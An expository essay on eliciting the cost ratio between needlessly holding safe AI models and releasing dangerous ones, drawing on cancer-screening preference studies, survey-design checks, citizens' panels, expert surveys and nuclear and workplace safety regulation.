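People who cannot compare dozens of tables may still be able to rank a few extreme results. Lombardo and colleagues suggest a set of five. Here they are for 1,000 models of which 50 are dangerous:

| Result | False alarms | Missed harms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every model | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Get 60% of each group wrong | 570 | 30 | 570 + 30R |
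| Release every model | 0 | 50 | 50R |
| Hold every dangerous model and 60% of acceptable ones | 570 | 0 | 570 |
| Release every acceptable model and 60% of dangerous ones | 0 | 30 | 30R |

Suppose the respondent thinks the table already runs from worst to best. They consider holding every model worse than getting 60% of each group wrong, so their R must be below 12.7. They also consider releasing every model worse than holding 570 acceptable ones, so their R must be above 11.4.

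The range is narrow because of where the five results happen to fall, and it depends on two judgements that the respondent might easily have made the other way. The analyst would learn much less from the same five results about someone more worried about missed harms. A person with an R of 50 would put releasing every model at the top and holding every model fourth, which would show only that R is above about 32. To get an upper bound, the analyst has to add a result with fewer missed harms, such as the earlier test's 190 false alarms and 5 missed harms. Anyone who prefers that result to holding every model has an R below 152.

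A required detection rate also contains a ratio. Andrade and Okajima (2020), in *Adaptive Covariate Acquisition for Minimizing Total Cost of Classification*, note that in medicine it is more common to set a minimum share of cases that a test must catch, such as 95%, than to put a cost on a missed case. Their method lets the user give that minimum instead of the cost. An analyst can work backwards from it if the test has several settings. Suppose a regulator requires a test to catch 90% of dangerous models, 5% of models are dangerous, and the test works as follows:

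| Setting | Dangerous models caught, of 50 | Acceptable models flagged, of 950 | Extra false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 (80%) | 76 (8%) | |
| Middle | 45 (90%) | 190 (20%) | 23 |
| Lenient | 47.5 (95%) | 380 (40%) | 76 |

The regulator chose the middle setting over the strict one, so its R should be at least 23, and over the lenient one, so its R should be at most 76. But a regulator who chose 90% because it sounded high may never have thought about false alarms. The inference also depends on the test. If a better test flagged 1%, 3% and 8% of acceptable models at the same three detection rates, the 90% requirement would imply an R between about 4 and 19. A regulator whose R was 50 should respond to the better test by demanding a higher detection rate.

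### What patients and doctors accept in cancer screening

Medicine has the best evidence on how people answer these questions, because screening programmes make the same two errors on a large scale. In 1997, Schwartz and colleagues posted a questionnaire to 800 American women and analysed the replies of 479 who had never had breast cancer. They asked how many false positives would be acceptable for each life that mammography saved. Of the women who replied, 63% would accept 500 or more, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. Schwartz and colleagues put the actual number between 30 and 200.

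*Women should be fully informed of the potential benefits and harms* (Kerlikowske and Ernster, 2000) objected that the survey did not describe the physical and psychological effects of a false positive. The criticism is fair, but ignorance of those effects does not seem to explain the answers, since 39% of the 76 women who had had a false positive themselves would accept 10,000 or more.

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, used a simpler choice experiment. Participants chose between a standard bowel scan that found 85% of cancers and an enhanced one that found 95%, which would find one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened. Boone and colleagues raised the number of extra false positives in steps from 0 to 4,250 and recorded the highest number each participant would accept. An interviewer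 explained that every false positive would lead to an unnecessary colonoscopy, which perforates the bowel in 1 case in 500.

| Respondents | Median extra false positives accepted for one more cancer | For one more polyp |
|---|---|---|
| 72 patients | 4,250 | 22 |
| 50 health professionals | 1,250 | 6 |
| Both groups, weighted equally | 2,250 | 6 |

These figures directly estimate R for this decision, since they give the number of extra false alarms that just balances one more detection. The median patient accepted the largest number offered, so a longer scale might have produced a higher figure.

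The cancer and polyp ratios differ by a factor of 375, but the respondents' choices account for only a factor of three. They accepted a 45-point rise in the false-positive rate to find 10% more cancers, and a 15-point rise to find 10% more polyps. The remaining factor of 125 comes from prevalence, because 25% of people have polyps and 0.2% have cancer. The participants did see the absolute numbers, but if they were reacting mainly to the percentages, the ratio of 2,250 reflects how rare bowel cancer is more than how much they fear it. Dangerous AI models may also be rare, so the same thing could happen in a release survey.

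The later choice experiments found lower ratios. Hall and colleagues got 205 false positives per ovarian cancer death avoided, and the published coefficients of Dennison and colleagues imply 110 to 200 per death. These ratios are not strictly comparable. Boone and colleagues cite the mammography survey as showing that women would accept 500 false positives to avoid one missed cancer, but the survey question was about lives saved. Finding a cancer does not always save a life, so a ratio per life should be higher than a ratio per cancer.

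The range of options offered probably also affects people's answers. Compared with no screening, the tests in the ovarian study caused between 33 and 400 false positives for each death they prevented, and the answer was 205, near the middle of that range. The bowel study offered ratios up to 4,250, and the median answer was 2,250. The mammography survey let women choose 10,000 or more, and over a third did. The diseases, respondents and descriptions all differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. But a committee that set the range of options for a survey on AI might influence the answer by doing so.

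Doctors also do not consistently tolerate more or fewer false alarms than patients. Boone and colleagues found that patients tolerated more than three times as many false positives as professionals did. In another experiment, *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, physicians seemed less bothered by false alarms than people eligible for screening. The share of healthy people whom a test correctly cleared accounted for 9.1% of the influence on physicians' choices, compared with 32.8% for people eligible for screening.

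### What carries over to rare catastrophes

None of these studies elicited R for AI release decisions, and it is unclear whether any published study has. Their ratios should not serve as a starting value. A person deciding on a bowel scan may suffer either error, a needless colonoscopy or a missed cancer. In an AI release, the people who lose from a needless hold are mostly not the people who die in an attack, so the question is partly about fairness. A needless month's hold is also a very different harm from a needless biopsy. Multiplying 205 false positives per death by 100 deaths, which gives 20,500, would therefore not produce a meaningful estimate.

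Respondents to a cancer screening survey can also draw on experience. Many know someone who has had cancer, and researchers can tell them roughly how often each error occurs. Nobody has comparable experience of a catastrophe caused by an AI model, so respondents to an AI survey will have to form an opinion from the description they are given. Their answers are likely to be more sensitive to wording than those of the women in the mammography survey.

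The practical lessons carry over better. People find it easier to compare options than to state a ratio, answers differ enough between groups that an average can mislead, and a substantial minority may refuse to make any trade-off. Medical researchers have also learned to build checks into the questionnaire, and an AI survey would need more of them.

### Answers that ignore the size of the harm

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that 2,000 birds would die, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. The number of birds hardly mattered, and people seem to have put a price on the idea of a dying bird or on doing something about oil ponds.

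The same thing could easily happen with AI, where "catastrophe" may bring to mind the same image whether the death toll is 100 or 100,000. To test this, the analyst can make both the deaths and the damage ten times larger for a random half of the respondents. If people care about each death equally, the median R should rise about tenfold, though not necessarily exactly, because some people give extra weight to large disasters and others may think the damage matters less as it grows. But if the median only goes from 50 to 60, the survey has measured how people feel about AI disasters in general, and the analyst should not use its R to set a threshold for a particular one.

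The analyst can run the same check on the false alarm by describing a ten-month hold instead of a one-month hold, which should reduce R to about a tenth. For both checks, it is better to show each version to a separate group, because someone who sees both will notice what the analyst is doing and may adjust the second answer to look consistent.

### Answers that depend on the wording

The question "How many needless holds would you accept to prevent one dangerous release?" presents preventing a disaster as the goal and needless holds as what must be accepted to achieve it. The analyst can also ask the reverse: "How many dangerous releases would you accept to avoid 1,000 needless holds?" Someone who answered 50 to the first question should answer 20 to the second. If they answer 2, the second wording gives an R of 500, ten times higher. Neither answer is the true one, so the analyst should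 report R as a range from 50 to 500 unless the respondent, after seeing both answers, settles on a figure they can explain.

"Needless" is a loaded word because it gives respondents information the developer could not have had at the time, and "catastrophic" is loaded in the other direction. Omissions from the questionnaire matter too. Members of the public who advised Dennison and colleagues recommended removing the harms of screening from the survey. The researchers kept the harms in, which was surely right, since respondents cannot weigh harms they have not heard about.

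People may also misunderstand what they are being asked to weigh. The review *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* describes a survey of 803 people in the Netherlands and Australia. At least half said they would always attend screening even if it overdiagnosed six cancers for each death it prevented, but only 33% picked the right definition of overdiagnosis. A few true-or-false questions at the start would reveal such misunderstandings, but Dennison and colleagues removed theirs after finding that they intimidated people and led some to drop out.

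Swing weights need a separate check because respondents often ignore the stated ranges. The analyst can tell one group that delay runs from none to 12 months and another that it runs from none to one month. The second group should give delay about a twelfth as many points as the first. If both groups give it the same points, the weights do not reflect the ranges and the analyst cannot calculate R from them.

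### People who refuse to trade

In the bowel study, 30 of the 122 participants (25%) would have accepted any number of false positives on offer to find one more cancer. This was true of 38% of patients and 6% of professionals. In the mammography survey, 62% of women did not want to take false positives into account when deciding about screening. In the study by Dennison and colleagues, about two-thirds of people favoured screening so strongly that the fitted model gave them a 76% to 92% chance of choosing a programme with harms and no benefits.

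Some of these people were probably answering a simpler question, such as whether finding cancer is good. Boone and colleagues tested for this by showing "stress-slides", which restated the possible harms, to participants who accepted the highest number of false positives. About a third of those who had refused to trade then changed their minds. Someone running an AI survey could similarly tell anyone who accepts 1,024 holds what patients and defenders would lose during 1,024 months of delay, spread across many models.

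Others refuse on principle. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, calls a choice between something sacred and something ordinary, such as a life and money, a *taboo trade-off*. In one of his experiments, people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a large sum on saving a child. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. They did not object to the delay in this way when he had to choose between two children. An analyst can therefore describe the false alarm in terms of deaths too, like those of the two hospital patients in the earlier example. If respondents will trade lives for lives but not lives for revenue, the analyst should record this as useful information about their values.

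The analyst should not drop everyone who refuses. If 38% of respondents have an R higher than any number on the list, the analyst can still calculate the median of the whole group, which is why Boone and colleagues used it. The average would depend on whatever number the analyst made up for the people who refused. If more than half refuse, the data give only a lower bound on the median.

### Strategic answers

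People who know how a survey will be used can have a reason to skew their answers. An employee who wants a model released can understate R, and a campaigner who wants the release stopped can overstate R. Medical surveys have less of this problem because few patients stand to gain from a particular ratio.

The median offers some protection against one extreme answer. If five people give R as 10, 20, 50, 80 and 100, the median is 50 and the average is 52. If the last person says 100,000 instead, the median is still 50, but the average rises to about 20,000. The median offers much less protection against a majority who share an interest, a problem that comes from how respondents are chosen.

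The analyst can also ask for R in several ways, so that exaggerated answers are hard to keep consistent. For instance, some questions can ask for R directly, while others ask respondents to choose between two tests, labeled only A and B, using tables of their errors. A person who claims an R of 500 but repeatedly prefers the tables that suit an R of 20 is either confused or exaggerating. The analyst can also compare a developer's stated R with the range implied by its past releases. These checks won't catch someone who exaggerates consistently, so respondents should at least give their reasons in writing, where others can challenge them.

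### Repeating the question and showing what it implies

An answer that changes from one week to the next is a poor basis for a threshold, but most studies repeat a question only within the same session, as Boone and colleagues did with one randomly chosen scenario. They also included a choice in which one scan was better in every respect, to find people who were not following the questions. In the ovarian study, 12 of the 250 women failed a similar check, and excluding them did not significantly change the results. Such checks catch inattention, but a person can pass them without having a settled view about the ratio.

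A better test is to ask again a few weeks later. The analyst should compare the answers as ratios, because a rise of 20 is a small change from 50 but a fivefold change from 5. It makes sense to decide beforehand how much change is tolerable. If most people's answers stay within a factor of three, p* roughly will too, and the analyst can check whether a change of that size would affect any pending decision.

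The most revealing check is to show respondents what their answer implies. In the bowel study, accepting 2,250 extra colonoscopies to find one more cancer means accepting four or five perforated bowels. Accepting 4,250, the median patient's figure, means accepting eight or nine. That patient should also want a colonoscopy after a clear result from the standard scan, since about 1 in 3,160 people with a clear result still has cancer, and an R of 4,250 means acting on any risk above 1 in 4,251. Probably few patients would agree to that. A professional with an R of 1,250 wouldn't have to, because the risk after a clear result is below their threshold of 1 in 1,251.

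The analyst of an AI survey can do the same with p*. If a respondent gives an R of 1,000, the analyst should explain that this means holding any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. With the earlier test and a base rate of 5%, the developer would have to hold every model, including those that passed. If the respondent finds this absurd, they can lower R, or they can keep R and say that far fewer than 5% of models are dangerous, in which case the disagreement was about the facts. The analyst should record both the original and revised answers so that later readers can see how much of the final R came from the respondent's first judgement and how much from seeing its consequences.

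## Choosing who supplies the weights and organising their input

An analyst could ask a developer's staff, a regulator, a group of scientists or a random sample of the public to weigh missed harms against false alarms, and would probably get a different R from each. In the hypothetical ledger, R was 10 when the developer counted only its own losses and 50 when the analyst counted everybody's. Someone should decide whose weights to use before anyone answers, because a person who has seen the answers can pick the group whose answer they prefer.

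### The case for and against each group

Developers know the most about their models and about what a delay would cost. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that they already set the weights, if only by default, through the safeguards they choose. The main objection to relying on developers is their conflict of interest. Staff may sincerely believe that a model is safe while owning shares that will be worth more if the company releases it. Developers could ease this worry by explaining why their limits differ from those in other industries, or by seeking outside guidance on acceptable risk, for which Stelling and colleagues gave almost every company a score of zero.

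Governments have a better claim to decide, as Koessler and colleagues argue. Voters can remove them, courts can review their decisions, and they already set limits for other dangerous industries. But governments have their own interests. A government that wants AI for its army or economy may set R too low, while an official who would take the blame for an attack, but not for a delayed cure, may set it too high.

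Technical experts are the best people to estimate probabilities, but this gives them no special right to decide how much a death matters compared with a delay. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, takes this view and calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates. Its models for that deliberation include the process behind aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, which is an odd choice because that was an expert process. The proposal does give a good reason to go beyond an expert process for AI. In uses such as emergency response, AI has neither an accident record nor a public consensus for experts to write down, so the process has to create that consensus.

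People who would suffer from a mistake have a strong claim to be heard, and they often know things an analyst does not. A hospital's engineers, for example, can say how long its generators would last after an attack on the power grid. But false alarms and missed harms both hurt people. A panel of grid operators would probably give a higher R than a panel of patients waiting for a new drug, so organisers who invite only one side largely determine the result. If the danger is a pandemic, everyone is affected, and no organisation can speak for everyone.

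Members of the public are affected by both kinds of error, and most have no stake in a particular developer. Their main weakness is lack of knowledge, which a good briefing can reduce. The most defensible arrangement is for a panel of ordinary citizens to hear from developers, experts and affected groups, and then give its own weights to a government body that takes responsibility for the final R. The weights then come from the group with the fewest conflicts of interest, and voters can hold the government to account for the R it chooses.

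### What AI experts prefer

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how far 166 experts agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Researchers from the intergovernmental OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Oxford University ran the survey in September and October 2024.

| Who should set thresholds? | Mean agreement |
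|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

Panels may have done well partly because the statement listed governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people as members, so nearly every respondent saw their own group included. Respondents did not have to say how a panel should settle its disagreements.

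Schuett and colleagues also asked who should have a say in the threshold without setting it. Agreement was highest for academic and research institutions (1.43), followed by civil society organisations (1.28), intergovernmental bodies (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04). It was lowest for the general public (0.66), and some respondents worried that the public lacks technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ask the public for probabilities, but a weak one for not asking how bad each error is. The statements were about whole thresholds, which depend on both probabilities and judgements of how bad each error is, so we can't tell whether the experts would give the public a larger role in choosing R.

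Respondents were neutral (−0.02) about basing risk thresholds on the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. They mildly supported using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Asking people to weigh false alarms against missed harms is different from observing how they drive, so the neutral score doesn't show whether respondents would support asking.

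The experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54, the second-highest score in the survey). They also agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). But experts have interests too, and the groups they most wanted to hear from include many of their own employers. Private-sector respondents gave a mean score of −0.08 on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, compared with 0.70 among the rest. About 22% of respondents worked in the private sector, and the overall mean was 0.54. If half of all respondents had worked there, the overall mean would have been about 0.31.

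The sample is also narrow. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's own network of AI experts and the rest established AI researchers. Fewer than half took part, and only 126 to 128 answered the questions about who should set thresholds. Two-thirds of those who gave a country lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. The OECD also ran an open online consultation, but it attracted only 45 people, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. An open invitation is therefore a poor way to learn what the general public thinks.

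### Who estimates and who values

Experts can estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous and what an attack would do, while a panel or regulator decides how much those consequences matter. Europe's aviation safety regulator, EASA, plans to keep technical assessments and value judgments separate in a public survey about AI, according to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*. EASA will ask people how much control humans should keep in five uses of AI, such as landing drones automatically. A system that the public accepts will still need technical certification, and EASA says it will not introduce a technically safe system without considering ethics and users' trust.

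The distinction is harder to maintain when experts estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. More than 270 experts took part, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Even in a scenario with "pragmatic" measures to reduce harm, they gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 70%.

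By contrast, in a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier tournaments) gave a median chance of about 2% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The two groups may disagree about the facts, but they were probably also picturing very different events, since the 24 risks include inequality and environmental harm. Deciding what counts as a catastrophe is a value judgement, and someone had to make it before any expert could give a number. Deciding which measures are pragmatic is also partly a value judgement, because it depends on what they may reasonably cost.

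Experts can also build their own weights into a probability estimate. Suppose a panel has chosen an R of 50, so p* is 2%. An expert thinks a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous but reports 3% to be on the safe side, so the developer withholds a model that it should have released. An expert who always triples the probability has in effect raised R from 50 to about 150 without telling anyone. Panel members can do the reverse by raising R because they distrust the experts' probability.

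The organisers can limit both problems by splitting each question in advance:

| Question | What experts supply | What the panel or regulator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model dangerous? | A probability, with a range | How much expected harm makes a model "dangerous" |
| What would an attack do? | Likely deaths, injuries and damage | How much each counts, and whether large attacks get extra weight |
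| What would a hold cost? | The benefits lost, and who loses them | Whether a loss to users counts as much as a loss to bystanders |
| How far should the analysis reach? | How long each consequence would last, and where | Which years and which countries count |

If the panel has not yet chosen a definition, experts can give an estimate for each plausible one. The panel should then choose one before it learns which pending models each would block. This won't remove every value judgement from the estimates, but it lets an outsider see who made the important ones.

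The organisers should also publish experts' interests. Saeri and the rest of the core team declare none, but note that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions two staff members of an Australian bank. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove many of the people who know most about the models. It would be better to report the estimates both with and without these experts.

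### The Australian survey on aviation safety

The best-known figure on what the public wants comes from a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, reports the result in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. He writes that flying kills about 150 people a year, or one for every 30 million passenger flights. He puts the risk from AI at 4,000 times that level or more, and at 30,000 times based on AI experts' estimates.

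Noetel's article does not give the calculation, but forecasts from the 2022 tournament reproduce both figures. The superforecasters' median forecasts were 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 2.13% for any AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If extinction kills all 8 billion people and a lesser catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of them, the expected toll is 0.38% + (1.75% × 0.1), or 0.555% of humanity, which is about 44 million people. Spread over 75 years, that is about 590,000 deaths a year, and dividing by 150 gives a ratio of roughly 4,000. The tournament's AI specialists gave 3% and 12%, for which the same calculation gives a ratio of about 28,000.

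If this reconstruction is right, the 4,000 compares worldwide deaths from all AI with worldwide deaths from all flights. Comparing one person's average risk from AI over a year with the risk of a single flight would instead give a ratio of about 2,200. About two-thirds of the total comes from the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, which is one of the hardest probabilities to estimate. Either way, the figure compares an estimated risk with a desired one and is not a cost ratio.

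The 94% figure does not give a cost ratio either, because nothing in Noetel's account suggests that respondents were told what they would have to give up for aviation-level safety. Any ratio inferred from their answer would also depend on the number of models released, even if nobody's view of the two errors changed. Suppose a regulator took the answer literally and limited deaths from AI to 150 a year. If releasing a dangerous model leads to 100 deaths on average, the limit allows 1.5 dangerous releases a year. With 100 releases a year, each model could have a 1.5% chance of being dangerous, which is the p* of someone with an R of about 66. With 1,000 releases a year, each could have a 0.15% chance, and the implied R would be about 670.

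Many respondents probably think AI has benefits they could lose. In a poll for Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 46% of Australians said that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, so 54% did not. If both samples are representative, at least 48% of Australians want aviation-level safety but do not think the risks outweigh the benefits. A survey has to state what these people would give up for safety before anyone can infer their R.

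Other questions in Noetel's survey did include a trade-off. Four in five respondents would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If each year of delay is equally bad, these people think a catastrophe is at least 222 times as bad as a year's delay (10 divided by 0.045). Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. For them, a catastrophe must be at least 99 times as bad as going without those benefits.

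These answers are closer to a cost ratio, but they concern the whole field of advanced AI rather than one model. They may also be insensitive to scale. Noetel reports that even a 50-year delay had majority support, although many respondents would then never see the benefits. The checks for insensitivity to scale would help show whether respondents care that much about avoiding a catastrophe.

### Running a panel

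A citizens' panel can avoid some of these problems because its members have time to learn what each error involves. The organisers should first publish a description of the two errors the panel will weigh, such as a needless one-month hold and a release that leads to 100 deaths on average.

Organisers can recruit panel members by sending invitations to perhaps 10,000 random addresses and drawing 60 people by lot from those who accept, so that the panel matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The panel should also match it in attitudes to AI, because people who are worried about AI may be more likely to accept. Payment and childcare help people who could not otherwise come. People who work for a developer, own a large stake in one, or campaign on AI should give evidence but not vote.

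A panel of 60 people is large enough for a good discussion but too small to estimate the population's median R precisely. Even if the panel were a perfectly random sample, that median could plausibly lie anywhere between the 22nd and 39th answers, with all 60 ranked from lowest to highest. If answers vary as much as they did in the cancer-screening studies, the 39th could be several times the 22nd. Organisers who need a narrower range can give the same briefing and questions to a larger sample online.

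The briefing should say what losses each error would cause, who would bear them and how long they would last, with ranges where experts disagree. People who favour release and people who favour restriction should both check the draft. Where they cannot agree on the text, each side can write its own page. The organisers can then ask a few outsiders which side the writers seem to favour, and should revise the briefing if most name the same side.

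Members then give their first answers and reasons in private, which records their views before a confident speaker can influence them. They discuss the question in moderated groups of six to eight, so that everyone has a chance to speak. Experts can answer factual questions but should leave before members start weighing the errors. Members should also see all the first answers without names, as in a Delphi study, so that a good argument gets attention even if a shy person made it.

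After the discussion, members answer again in private. Suppose five of them gave R as 5, 20, 50, 200 and 1,000 in the first round and 20, 40, 50, 100 and 200 in the second. The median is still 50, but the highest answer is now ten times the lowest instead of 200 times. Members may have learned something from one another, or those at the extremes may have given in to the group. The reasons they give for changing their answers can help to show which happened. For example, a member might move from 1,000 to 200 after learning that a hold would delay repairs to hospital software, or only because everyone else gave a lower number.

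The organisers should publish the briefing, both rounds of answers and the reasons panel members gave, including those in the minority, with names removed. If the regulator then chooses an R outside the range of the panel's answers, it should explain why in writing. Otherwise a ministry or a developer could hold a panel, ignore it and still claim public support.

### What discussion and public input have changed

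Good evidence from other fields suggests that discussion can change how people weigh a cost. In the late 1990s, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls, in which a random sample of customers answered questions, read a balanced briefing, talked in small groups with experts on hand, and answered again. The share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from about half to more than 80%. The companies then invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state required renewable energy by law. The shift may partly reflect what people felt comfortable saying in front of others, though they knew their own bills would rise.

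Citizens' assemblies have also dealt with questions on which people refuse to trade one value for another. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens met over several weekends in 2016 and 2017 to discuss the constitutional ban on abortion. After hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, 64% of the members who voted supported legal abortion without restriction as to reasons. The government held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The assembly is evidence that citizens can handle a hard moral question, but it is weaker evidence that they can agree on an R, because they did not have to produce a number.

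The Delphi study of AI risks produced a ranking of risks for policymakers. Experts could revise their probabilities over three rounds in late 2025. It is too early to tell whether any developer will change a threshold because of the study. Its results could inform estimates of p, but p for a single model is much narrower than the chance that AI of any kind causes a catastrophe by 2030.

AI developers have asked for public input mainly on how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and found that it was about as capable as a model trained on the company's own rules, and less biased. The company later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025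 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge its models' answers, then changed parts of its published rules for model behaviour.

These exercises show that developers can recruit a broad group and act on what it says. But the developers chose the questions and decided which suggestions to accept, and neither company seems to have asked how many needless holds would be worthwhile to prevent one dangerous release. Acting on the answer could cost a developer far more than adopting a new rule about tone or fairness. The US nuclear regulator offers a closer precedent. Koessler and colleagues note that it consulted the public in the early 1980s when setting limits on risk.

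### People abroad and future people

A national panel leaves out most of the people a release could harm. The Australians in Noetel's survey, for example, were largely judging systems that American or Chinese companies will release under other countries' rules. Leaving foreigners out can change R a great deal. In the ledger, a missed harm does $5.1 billion of damage before subtracting the $100 million that a delay would have cost. If a fifth of the damage and half of the cost of delay fall on the developer's own country, a government that counts only its own residents gets an R of about 19 instead of 50, and p* rises from 2.0% to 4.9%.

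Counting everyone will not always raise R. A model that gives medical advice may be most useful in countries with few doctors, where people would lose the most from a needless hold. A regulator should therefore ask them about both errors. It could run panels in several countries with the same briefing and compare the answers. It could also convene a single international panel, like the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change, which drew 100 members by lot from around the world. At a minimum, it can invite comments from other governments. The Espoo Convention already requires this for projects, such as power stations, that could do significant environmental damage across a border.

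We can't ask future people what they want, but we can make reasonable guesses about their interests. Someone born in 2080 will hardly notice whether a model came out in March or April of 2027, but they will care if an engineered disease is still circulating or a catastrophe has destroyed the institutions they would have relied on. Their R would probably be higher than ours when the hold is short and the harm is permanent. This may not hold for a ban lasting decades, which could leave them poorer or less healthy.

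A person appointed to speak for future generations, such as Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, could give evidence to the panel. Organisers could also ask some members to answer as if they were living decades from now. When researchers tried this in the Japanese town of Yahaba, residents who imagined themselves in 2060 gave more weight to long-term needs than residents who spoke for themselves. These answers are still guesses by present-day people, so they should not count as the votes of future people.

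Calculating R twice, with and without future generations, is more transparent. Suppose permanent damage would harm later generations as much in total as the attack harms people alive now, while a month's delay would not harm them at all. R in the ledger then rises from 50 to 101, and p* falls from 2.0% to about 1.0%. If the model's chance of being dangerous is between those two figures, the decision depends on how much future people count, and the panel should decide that directly instead of leaving it to the analyst's discount rate.

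## Structuring the regulator's part

A government that takes responsibility for the cost ratio R still has to decide how to express it. It could publish a value, but regulators in other fields have mostly worked indirectly. There are at least four ways to do this.

| Form | Precedent | What the regulator publishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | UK nuclear safety | The highest acceptable probability of a harm | Limits for the same harm vary enormously, and a limit doesn't show how anyone weighed the errors |
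| Stated multiplier | The UK duty to reduce risk | How far the cost of a safety measure may exceed its benefit | The result depends on the estimates being multiplied |
| Elicited preferences | A US survey on obesity devices | The trade-offs that affected people accept | The people who gain from an AI release are often not the people at risk |
| Optimised error rate | A proposal for drug trials | The acceptable rate of wrong approvals for each kind of case | The rate has to change with the test and the base rate |

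### A fixed limit

After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, British regulators published the two limits mentioned earlier on a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Limits like these let the operator find the cheapest way to meet them. Koessler and colleagues think this freedom could encourage AI companies to invent better safeguards, but they warn that regulators would need a lot of expertise to check each company's risk estimates.

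Limits on large accidents offer little guidance on what number to choose. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite British limits for transporting dangerous substances and Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels:

| | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| British transport limits | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Swiss installation limits | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

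The British limits are 100,000 times looser than the Swiss ones. In the hypothetical ledger, a dangerous model could have a 10% chance of leading to an attack that kills 1,000 people. If a regulator applied the British upper limit to the year after release, the cut-off probability p* would be 1 in 1,000 and R would be about 1,000. Under the Swiss upper limit, p* would be 1 in 100 million and R would be about 100 million. No existing test could show that a capable model met the Swiss limit.

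Part of the gap may come from what each limit covers. US regulators used to limit the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. An AI regulator that copied an industry-wide limit and applied it to each model would be much more permissive than the original regulator intended.

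A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. This would help against deliberate manipulation, but small errors in the same direction would still compound. If each of five estimates is 20% too low, their product is 67% too low.

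### A stated multiplier

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner's death, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Court of Appeal took this to mean that an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule therefore gives safety more weight than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would.

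The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the duty, has no formula for how much more than the benefit must be spent. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis cites factors from the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. In the guidance's example, a chemical plant will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating this risk would be worth about £9,300. With a factor of 10, the owner might have to spend up to about £93,000.

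We can apply the same factors to the costs and benefits of delaying an AI model's release. A month's delay costs society $100 million and prevents $5.1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous.

| Multiplier on the harm prevented | Cut-off probability p* | Equivalent R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra weight) | 1.96% | 50 |
| 2 | 0.98% | 101 |
| 3 | 0.65% | 152 |
| 10 | 0.20% | 509 |

Of the four forms, this one shows most plainly how much a regulator favours safety, and the regulator can state the multiplier without first putting a value on every consequence. But the regulator must also specify whose costs the company has to count. When the developer counted only its own costs, R was only 10, because most of the harm fell on other people. Multiplying the developer's own losses from a missed harm by 3 would raise R to 32, which is still lower than society's R without a multiplier.

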